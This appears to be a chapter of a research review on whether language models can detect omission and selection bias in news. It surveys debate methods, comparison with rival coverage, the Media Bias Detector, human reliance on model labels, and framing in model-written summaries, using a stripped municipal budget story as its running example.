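Longer debates don't reliably help. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), accuracy fell as the number of rounds grew. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a model that revised their own answers alone did at least as well on hard exam questions as copies that debated. One exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), in which models inferred unstated product details from text and images. Debate reached 87.9 percent accuracy, compared with 86.7 percent for a majority vote among ten answers.

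Mixing different models may make debate more useful. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of identical models. But switching the news system's evidence and framing agents to two other, weaker models changed its F1 by only 0.1 points. The agents in that system don't respond to one another, so using a different model for one agent can't change another agent's answer.

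Majority voting can make omissions harder to catch. Suppose a model calls the stripped budget story biased in 20 percent of its answers. If the answers are independent, a majority of nine will call it biased only about 2 percent of the time. Flagging the story if at least one of the nine answers calls it biased would raise that to 87 percent. But if the model also calls the complete story biased in 10 percent of its answers, the same rule would flag it 61 percent of the time.

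## Does comparing an article with other coverage reveal what it omits?

A rival newspaper might have printed the $1.6 million figure missing from the stripped budget story. Comparing the two articles could then give the model that figure, which debate between models can't supply, and prompt it to notice the omission.

### Subtracting one article from the rest

The method has five steps:

1. Gather several outlets' articles on the same event.
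2. Split each article into statements, usually one per sentence.
3. Merge statements that report the same fact in different words.
4. Rate how important each remaining statement is to the event.
5. For each article, list the important statements that it doesn't contain.

Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, write the last step as a formula:

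cᵢ = Iₑ − dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the set of statements in article i, and Iₑ is the set of important statements from all the articles on event e. The minus sign means removing the statements in dᵢ from Iₑ, which leaves cᵢ, the set of important statements missing from article i.

Suppose two other papers covered the budget meeting. The *Courier* wrote: "Administration will cost the town $12 million, up from $10 million. Staff who used to count under other departments account for $1.6 million of the increase. The council votes on March 14." The *Gazette* wrote: "The administration budget has grown by $2 million to $12 million, but $1.6 million of the growth is a bookkeeping change that moved existing staff into the category. Forty residents attended the meeting."

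| Statement | Stripped story | *Courier* | *Gazette* | Important? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration spending rose from $10 million to $12 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1.6 million of the rise pays for staff from other departments | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The council votes on March 14 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hale says residents are paying more for desks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brandt says the budget keeps libraries and road crews | Yes | No | No | No |
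| Forty residents attended | No | No | Yes | No |

The stripped story contains two of the three important statements, so its list of omissions has one entry, the $1.6 million. The quotes from Hale and Brandt don't change this. The *Gazette*'s list also has one entry, the date of the vote, but few readers would call that omission biased. The method finds missing facts, but someone still has to decide whether a missing fact slants the article.

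Steps 3 and 5 also depend on software that recognizes when two sentences report the same fact. If it fails to match two wordings of the same fact, it reports an omission that isn't there, as Jaradat and colleagues acknowledge. If it treats different claims as the same, it could merge the *Gazette*'s first sentence with the plain statement that spending rose by $2 million, and the explanation would disappear from the list.

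### The cherry-picking study

Jaradat and colleagues concentrated on step 4, rating importance. They collected news articles that 41 outlets published between December 2019 and January 2021 and chose 82 controversial events, such as the attack on the US Capitol. Ten annotators, all from one university lab, read an article on each event from a source with little bias, such as Reuters, and rated the importance of statements from other coverage of the event. The researchers kept 3,346 examples that at least three people had rated with at least 75 percent agreement.

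The best model, the language model Longformer trained on these ratings, reached an F1 of 0.887 at separating "very important" statements from the rest when given 500 words of neutral coverage with each statement. Coverage of the event made a large difference. A small BERT model that received only the statement was 61.9 percent accurate, slightly worse than the roughly 64 percent it would have scored by calling every statement very important. With 100 words from Reuters, its accuracy rose to 84.6 percent.

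Part of that gain may be circular, because the annotators had just read a neutral article when they rated the statements, and the model received neutral coverage too. A model could therefore score well by checking whether Reuters had included a fact. If Reuters left out a decisive fact, both the annotators and the model might rate it low.

The 0.887 also applies only to the importance ratings. The researchers had no labels showing which articles omitted something, so they tested the whole method indirectly. They ran it on 2,453 other events, calculated the average number of missing statements per article for each outlet, and compared these averages with the outlets' bias ratings from AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check. The correlations were 0.32 and 0.28, and neither was statistically significant.

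Left-leaning outlets missed 15.1 important statements on average, right-leaning outlets 8.9 and center outlets 8.4, though the center average comes from only two outlets. The count also isn't adjusted for article length, so an outlet that publishes short articles would look more biased than one that publishes long ones. These results are weak evidence that the method works, but they don't show that it fails, since an outlet can be biased in other ways.

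### Event context in BASIL

An earlier paper, *Context in Informational Bias Detection*, trained a classifier to find the BASIL sentences that annotators had marked for informational bias. One version received only the sentence, and another also received all three outlets' articles on the event. The other outlets' articles could help the classifier identify a detail that one outlet added, but BASIL has no labels for omissions, so the test could not measure whether the classifier found them.

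The rival articles raised F1 from 42.2 to 44.1 percent. Recall rose from 41.3 to 49.6 percent, while precision fell from 43.1 to 39.7. So the classifier found about 100 more of the 1,221 biased sentences in the data, but wrongly flagged about 250 more neutral ones.

Adding other coverage helped the classifier most on articles that a human annotator had judged centrist, where F1 rose by 2.7 points, compared with 1.9 points on left-leaning articles and a statistically insignificant 0.7 on right-leaning ones. Recall for bias outside quotations rose from 28.3 to 39.1 percent. On sentences that also contained loaded words, the extra articles made the classifier slightly worse.

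Even this small improvement may not be reliable. Guo and Zhu (2022), in *Modeling Multi-level Context for Informational Bias Detection*, retrained both versions and got an F1 of 42.9 percent with the rival articles and 42.1 without. They had halved the number of training passes to save time, which may have hurt the larger model. They also report identical precision and recall for the two versions despite the different F1 scores, so at least one of those rows contains an error.

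Guo and Zhu's system, which links related sentences in a network, reached 46.1 percent. Links within and between the three articles worked about as well (45.8) as links between nearby sentences in a single article (45.5). An earlier training step had already used all three articles, so this comparison doesn't isolate their full effect. Still, using coverage from other outlets has not produced a large gain on BASIL.

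### Detecting misinformation through omissions

More recent systems look for omissions directly, but they use them to decide whether a text is misinformation. OmiGraph, the system in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (December 2025), works as follows:

1. It searches news from the previous three days for the coverage most similar to the text.
2. It splits the text and the coverage into sentences, which become the points of a graph.
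3. GPT-4o mini compares the two sets of sentences and describes what the text leaves out and why, for example "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". These descriptions become links in the graph.
4. A neural network combines information along the links and adds the result to an ordinary misinformation detector.

The researchers had a language model sort the omissions that OmiGraph found in 1,000 texts, which produced eight types.

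| Type of omission | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|
| Contextual | Relevant background |
| Complexity | Details that complicate a simple account |
| Comparative | Figures needed to judge a statistic |
| Impact | Likely consequences |
| Accountability | Who is responsible |
| Severity | Details that show how serious a situation is |
| Stakeholder | Other viewpoints or public reactions |
| Political context | Political circumstances or motives |

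Leaving out the $1.6 million would be a comparative omission. Comparative and stakeholder omissions were more common in misinformation than in real news, while complexity omissions were more common in real news. Quoting both parties removes the most obvious stakeholder omission but doesn't supply a missing comparison.

OmiGraph improved nine existing detectors by an average of 5.4 F1 points on English and Chinese posts. With BERT as the detector, F1 rose from 71.1 to 75.3 percent in English and from 78.5 to 84.1 percent in Chinese.

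It is doubtful how much of this gain came from finding real omissions. In another test on the English posts, the researchers removed the news coverage and had a language model invent what each text might have left out. F1 was still 74.2 percent, so invented omissions produced almost three quarters of the gain. Inventing omissions could be useful when no coverage exists, but the result suggests the detector benefits largely from a model's guesses about a suspicious text. The texts were also labeled only as real or fake, and a fake post can be easy to recognize for reasons unrelated to omission.

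The explanations can also be unfair. One genuine Chinese post reported that a power company in Nanjing had inspected local lines and equipment. OmiGraph listed a national statement about tight power supplies in southern China as omitted information, and gave avoiding public concern about shortages as the motive. The prompt stated that omissions reflect intentional exclusion, which encourages the model to find a motive even in an ordinary local report.

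*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) changed the third step. For each pair of a sentence and a related article, Llama 3.1 8B writes a short description of a fact in the article that is missing from the sentence, or reports that nothing is missing. F1 was 78.6 percent on the same English data and 88.7 percent on the Chinese, about 2.6 and 2.8 points above OmiGraph's best results. In English, removing the related coverage lowered F1 by about 4.4 points, and keeping the links without the descriptions lowered it by about 3. Describing the missing fact therefore seems to add something beyond linking related articles.

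The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the published English scores can't all be right. Accuracy is 80.8 percent, but F1 is 79.3 for real news and 78.0 for misinformation. With two labels, accuracy can't be higher than both F1 scores.

The approach would also need changes for full news articles. It compares coverage with one sentence at a time, and the English texts average only about 1.4 sentences. In the complete budget story, the accounting change that explains the 20 percent rise appears one sentence after the rise is reported, so a sentence-by-sentence comparison would wrongly report it as missing. The system also cuts each related article to 256 tokens, so it would miss facts that other outlets reported near the end.

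### Facts that neither side mentions

A fact can be missing from both parties' accounts of an event. NewsLens, Bose's system with a progressive and a conservative reader, tries to list such facts. For the budget story, the list might include the accounting change if neither Hale's nor Brandt's supporters would think to raise it.

NewsLens doesn't compare an article with other coverage. Bose collected 15 articles, from three or four outlets on each of four topics, but the system processes each article alone. Any fact it reports as missing therefore comes from the model's general knowledge or its guesses.

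The model may have copied some entries from the prompt. For an article about Kashmir on the Indian site Republic World, Bose reports that both readings missed independent verification of casualty figures and the prospects for a long-term diplomatic solution. Both items appear almost word for word in the worked example supplied with the model's instructions. Bose describes the example as neutral and separate from the test articles, but it concerns the same conflict. A larger test would need a worked example on a different subject.

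### Records and background

A system can retrieve the records behind a story, or background about its source, instead of rival articles. The 2026 systems that do this were built for purposes other than finding omissions.

*Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a newsroom tool that searches documents about Jeffrey Epstein. A reporter enters a name, and the tool produces a report listing what the documents contain about that person and what is new compared with existing coverage. It produced more than 60 reports in the first weeks of the investigation. A search for omissions also needs to start with records and check them against articles. A similar tool could compare the council's accounts with news coverage and show that no newspaper had mentioned the reclassified staff. But reporters used this tool to find stories, and its reports don't rate earlier articles for bias.

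In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) built a collection of 21,921 web documents about 200 news outlets, which language models use to write background checks on an outlet's ownership, funding, politics and record of errors. They measured what share of the facts in a human-written check also appeared in the model's version. Retrieval helped seven of the eight models slightly. GPT-5 mini gained the most, from 24.8 to 27.8 percent, but its error rate also rose slightly, from 4.8 to 5.5 percent.

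Nichols and colleagues measured the quality of the background checks and did not test whether a check improves a judgment about an article. A check might make some judgments worse, because an outlet's name alone can change the label a model gives the same text. A page about the outlet's politics wouldn't mention the $1.6 million, and it could strengthen that effect.

No system published in 2026 appears to have been tested for whether retrieved records or background make a model's bias ratings of news articles more accurate. The test with matched budget stories could measure this if some runs also included the rival articles.

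### Which missing facts should count?

Comparing an article with other coverage can't reveal a fact that every outlet left out. Better models won't remove this limit, because it comes from the method itself. Comparing American newspapers with one another before the 1991 Gulf War would have revealed little about negotiation, which hardly any of them discussed. Where records exist, they are the best way to find such omissions. Wessel and colleagues give the example of an article that reports a 15 percent rise in crime without mentioning that the police had changed how they count incidents. A police notice about the change would reveal the omission even if no reporter had read it. There may be no similar record to show which peace proposals deserved coverage, though foreign coverage could help.

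An article will also seem to omit far more when compared with outlets hostile to its politics than with outlets that share them. Jaradat and colleagues partly address this problem. They replaced the neutral article with a summary of one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, and their models rated importance about as well. Opposed outlets can supply different material. *You're Not Gonna Believe This* (2025) found that CNN and Fox News both mostly reported facts, but CNN relied more on formal experts and Fox more on direct quotes and other media.

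Automatic searches can undo that variety. OmiGraph ranks coverage by its similarity to the text under review, so a slanted article may bring up others with the same slant. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), researchers searched for evidence on 500 claims using model-written texts that were favorable, unfavorable or neutral toward each claim. The three searches returned substantially different documents, but the scores for the questions and answers built from that evidence barely changed. A safer search would use only the event, place and date, and would require results from outlets with different politics.

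People may also disagree about which facts are important. The annotators in the cherry-picking study came from one lab, and the researchers discarded statements on which the annotators disagreed too much. When the best model had to distinguish "very important", "kind of important" and "not very important", its F1 fell from 0.887 to 0.717. Counting how many outlets report a fact doesn't solve the problem of judging importance. A summarizing program that relies on repetition did worse than the other models, and Jaradat and colleagues point out that a key piece of evidence may appear only rarely.

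Asking only whether a missing fact would change the reader's conclusion should reduce the disagreement. *What's Left Unsaid?* applies this test to news previews. A model writes down what a reader would conclude from the headline and image, then from the full article. The preview is misleading if the missing information substantially changes the conclusion. Three people checked the results and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of at least 0.81.

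That is far above the alpha of 0.18 for context bias among people who couldn't see what was missing, which supports the idea that many of them were guessing. But the previews were easier to judge, because the researchers had kept only those that two models labeled the same way. Partisans might still disagree about harder cases, even when they can see the full article.

Comparison can also mistake facts that emerged later for omissions. If the council disclosed the accounting change on Thursday, a reporter writing on Tuesday night could not have included it. OmiGraph and the system by Li and colleagues avoid this by using only coverage from before the text appeared, going back three and seven days respectively. This rule excludes too much coverage of breaking news. The *Courier* and the *Gazette* would probably publish their reports on the council meeting at the same time as the stripped story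 or a few hours later, so neither would qualify.

Checking when a fact became available would be better than checking when a rival printed it. If the accounts were public on Monday, Wednesday's *Gazette* is fair evidence of what the reporter could have known on Tuesday. If they came out on Thursday, the reporter was not at fault for omitting them, although someone who reads the article a year later will still be misled. A system could report separately whether the reporter left out available facts and whether the article misleads readers now.

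Short articles have to leave things out, so a raw count of missing statements penalizes them for being short. The test in *What's Left Unsaid?* avoids this by ignoring omissions that don't change the reader's conclusion. Models don't yet apply it reliably. Qwen3-VL 8B caught 42 percent of the misleading previews and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. A version that reasons first caught 71 percent but wrongly flagged 32 percent. After training on examples that contrasted the two conclusions, an 8B model caught 88 percent and wrongly flagged 16 percent.

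A lack of space is also a weaker excuse for leaving out context than it seems. The researchers kept only misleading headlines they could correct with at most three added words. The complete budget story explains the increase in a full sentence, but a reporter with less room could write that spending rose 20 percent, "mostly because of an accounting change", which adds six words.

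## What happens when these models rate, summarize or rewrite the news?

The Media Bias Detector, a public tool from the University of Pennsylvania, compares news coverage by checking the homepages of 21 outlets five times a day and labeling the 20 most prominent articles on each. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and analyzes more than 140,000 articles that ten of the outlets published in 2024.

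GPT-4o does most of the labeling. It receives each article without information about the outlet, which removes one known source of error.

| Text | What the model records |
|---|---|
| Article | Topic; whether it is a report, an analysis or an opinion piece; political lean from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican); tone from −5 (negative) to +5 (positive) |
| Headline | Lean and tone, separately from the article |
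| Sentence | Whether it is a fact, an opinion, something in between or a quotation; its tone; which party it mentions |
| Quotation | Who is speaking, with the person's occupation and affiliation |

None of these labels measures bias directly. Haider and colleagues argue that doing so requires an unbiased version for comparison, and that one rarely exists. Readers who disagree about whether an article is fair may still agree that it has a gloomy tone or favors Democrats.

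If Hale and Brandt belonged to the national parties, the stripped budget story would probably score near zero on lean and tone, with one quotation counted for each party. Those labels would all be correct, but they would not show the omission. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect false balance in a single article and warn that a neutral article can still be biased.

The tool measures selection by counting across many articles. In 2024, the ten outlets published more than four times as many articles about who was ahead in the presidential race as about all policy topics combined. A model judging one article at a time could not have found that. The count doesn't show how much policy coverage the outlets should have published, but readers can compare it with the outlets' stated priorities.

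For major events, the software groups articles about the same event and then groups similar factual sentences within them. The website shows which outlets mentioned each of the top facts. If the council meeting were national news and most outlets explained the $1.6 million, a reader could see which one had not. But the top facts are the ones many articles repeat, so an explanation that appeared in only one paper would probably not make the list. The published accuracy tests cover how well the software groups articles but not how well it groups facts, which is the step most relevant to omission.

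### Checking a label or choosing one

The developers have had people check the labels in two ways. For *MEDIA BIAS DETECTOR* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025), annotators read the model's answers and judged whether they were coherent and sound. The developers preferred this to independent labeling because reasonable people often disagree about an article's lean and tone. For the 2026 paper, three doctoral students in communication independently labeled 50 news articles. Their ratings of lean had an average correlation of 0.76 with one another and 0.80 with GPT-4o's. For tone, the averages were 0.77 and 0.79.

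The sample contained equal numbers of articles from each part of the scale. Strongly partisan articles are easy to tell apart, so the correlations would probably be lower for ordinary news. Neither method measured whether an article left out an important fact.

People who check a model's label may catch fewer omissions than people who label the story independently. Suppose the model labels the stripped budget story neutral because it quotes both council leaders and reports the figures in plain language. Everything in that explanation is true, so a person checking it has little reason to object. Someone who chooses a label before seeing the model's answer may at least wonder why spending rose by a fifth.

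People tend to accept a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people per excerpt. For the main set of 200 excerpts, on health and vaccination in New York, the majority of annotators working without help chose 40 percent of GPT-4's labels. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, the majority accepted 81 to 87 percent of them. Scoring GPT-4 against the assisted labels instead of the unassisted ones raised its F1 from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers had not changed. Annotators who saw GPT-4's labels felt more confident but did not work faster.

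Trust in AI can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced.

These experiments show that people move toward the answer they are given, but none of them measured omissions separately. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) illustrates why such evidence is scarce. Workers checked the people, places and other entities software had identified in texts, and the software scored higher against their judgments than against labels made beforehand. But the workers could not add entities the software had missed, so the researchers could not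 analyze those errors.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six physicians edited AI-drafted notes. One draft described procedures that nobody had performed, and five of the six physicians removed the false statement. Six drafts had omissions, but Song, Park and colleagues don't report how often the physicians repaired them. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues described earlier, physicians reviewing AI drafts caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which is evidence against the idea that reviewers are especially likely to miss omissions.

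People who label independently also overlook things, and they take longer. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labeled what a text reveals about its speaker. They were usually right when they applied a label, but for most labels their recall was often only about 0.5, and the model found some cases they had missed. In a small test with two annotators, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found that hiding the model's answers lowered agreement only slightly and made labeling take about 50 percent longer.

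In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators see the model's answer only after recording their own, which combines the advantages of both methods. For news, they would also need the accounts or a rival article.

### Summaries that add a frame

A summary can omit context that the reporter included. The full budget story explains the 20 percent rise, but a one-sentence summary might keep the percentage and drop the explanation.

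In *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025, revised May 2026), Pastorino and Moosavi measured how often summaries impose an interpretation. They classed 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles as framed or not framed. A framed summary presents the event through a recognizable interpretation, by emphasis, omission, evaluative wording or assigning blame. In one example, the human-written summary reports a study's finding that donkey and goat meat had been sold as burgers in South Africa, while a system's summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal".

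Three GPT models voted on each summary. An expert in framing analysis labeled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases, and agreed with the models' majority fairly well (kappa 0.616). Of the summaries that the models called framed, the experts agreed on 77.8 percent. Of those that the models called not framed, the experts considered 16.3 percent framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to adjust each system's score:

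framing rate = 0.778 × (share called framed) + 0.163 × (share called not framed)

If the models call half of a system's summaries framed, its adjusted rate is 0.389 + 0.082, or about 47 percent.

Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often had higher framing rates than the human-written summaries. The human rate was about 53 percent in political news, which nearly all of the larger models exceeded, and 31 percent in health and science, which many of them exceeded. Smaller, older systems often had lower rates than the human-written summaries, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey a clear interpretation. Additional training on the BBC summaries was associated with less framing.

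The comparison with people is less certain than the comparison between systems. The experts labeled only machine-written summaries, so the adjustment may not suit human-written ones. Framed texts were also somewhat longer, which could explain a small part of the difference. The systems date from 2024 or earlier, and the results don't separate framing by omission from framing by wording.

These findings are compatible with those of Kennedy and colleagues, who found that summaries meant to lean left or right drifted toward the center. Calling the sale of donkey meat a scandal, for example, frames the event without favoring a party.

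### Articles written from balanced opinions

*Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025) tested whether balanced material leads to balanced articles. Yoo and Shin gave seven models ten invented interview statements on each of 31 political topics. They used five splits between left-leaning and right-leaning statements, from 1:9 to 9:1, and worded the positions either openly or indirectly. Each model wrote five articles for every combination, for a total of 10,850. GPT-4o then classified each article as left, neutral or right from its headline, quotations and narrative.

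When the statements were evenly split, on average only 11 percent of a model's articles were neutral. The share ranged from 6.5 percent for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 23.9 percent for Mixtral, and was 6.8 percent for GPT-4o.

The prompt probably explains much of this. Yoo and Shin told each model that it was a journalist "not obligated to maintain neutrality" and could take any position. They argue that the prompt did not cause the slant, because the models differed from one another and did not produce equal numbers of left, neutral and right articles. But every model was allowed to be partisan, so the differences between them can't show what they would have written without that permission. The study would have needed a second set of articles, written in response to an ordinary request for a news report, to show that.

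The finding on quotations is harder to attribute to the prompt, which told the models not to distort what people had said. In 33 to 38 percent of quotations, depending on the model, a speaker from one side appeared to support the other. All seven models reversed openly political statements more often than indirect ones, which suggests that the reversals did not come mainly from misreading indirect statements. Of GPT-4o's reversals, 52 percent moved a speaker from right to left, compared with 67 percent of the DeepSeek model's. GPT-4o's scoring closely matched that of two people in a check of 150 articles, but all the articles were about immigration and written by one model.

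A test of balance that counts speakers would miss reversed quotations. If a model wrote that Brandt considered administration spending out of control, the story would still quote both leaders. A reader or a bias detector would need the original interview to notice the error.

### Harms on both sides

Labels can change what people believe about an outlet. Wang, Haider and colleagues asked 150 people about the *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage of the economy. At first, a quarter didn't know the paper well enough to answer, and the rest were split almost evenly among pro-Democratic, pro-Republican and neutral. After using the Media Bias Detector, which labeled most of that coverage neutral, 101 of the 150 chose neutral. One participant concluded that the paper had "the most balanced takes on business matters", a stronger claim than the label supports. Participants trusted the labels more when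 they learned that people check them.

Some participants may simply have repeated what they had just looked up. The survey also didn't use articles with a known slant, so the claim that a "neutral" badge makes slanted work more credible is still a plausible inference.

Bias detectors may penalize outspoken outlets more than equally selective outlets that use plain language, but this is also an inference. Liu's experiment showed that models detect changed wording better than changed order, but no one has compared outlets that omit equally important facts in different styles. The Media Bias Detector's average lean for each outlet closely matches two earlier rankings, based on audiences and on human ratings. Its models' sensitivity to wording has therefore probably not badly distorted the left-to-right order of outlets, although that order doesn't show how much each outlet leaves out.

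There is no evidence yet that publishers add token quotes to improve an automated rating, but they would have a reason to if ratings affected their traffic or advertising. The reporters Tuchman studied were already using opposing quotes to protect themselves from critics. A second quote gives the other party a chance to answer, but it doesn't necessarily supply a missing fact.

The evidence on rewriting is stronger. In a study by Kuo and colleagues, people still found bias in many of the paragraphs that GPT-4o mini rewrote, though it is unclear whether the bias was in the choice of facts. A model that rewrites the stripped budget story from its text alone can't restore the $1.6 million, and smoother wording could make a slanted selection of facts harder to notice.

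Tools that label fair reporting as biased also do harm. Tests have repeatedly found such false alarms, especially for factual reports on heated subjects. The Media Bias Detector has a related problem. Its developers report that the model associates climate change and women's health care with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argues. A careful report on climate science could therefore get a Democratic label because of its topic. It is unknown how much such labels reduce an outlet's readership or damage its reputation.

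Whether false alarms or missed bias are worse depends on how people use the result. An editor who gets a private warning before publication can check the council's accounts and dismiss a false alarm in minutes, so a tool for editors can flag too much without doing much harm. False alarms do more harm when the result is a public badge. If a tool checked 140,000 fair articles a year and wrongly flagged 5 percent, it would publicly label 7,000 of them biased. Raising the threshold would reduce that number but label more slanted articles "neutral". For the budget story, a more limited label such as "Even wording, both parties quoted, missing facts not checked" would avoid both errors, because it is accurate for both the complete version and the one with facts removed.
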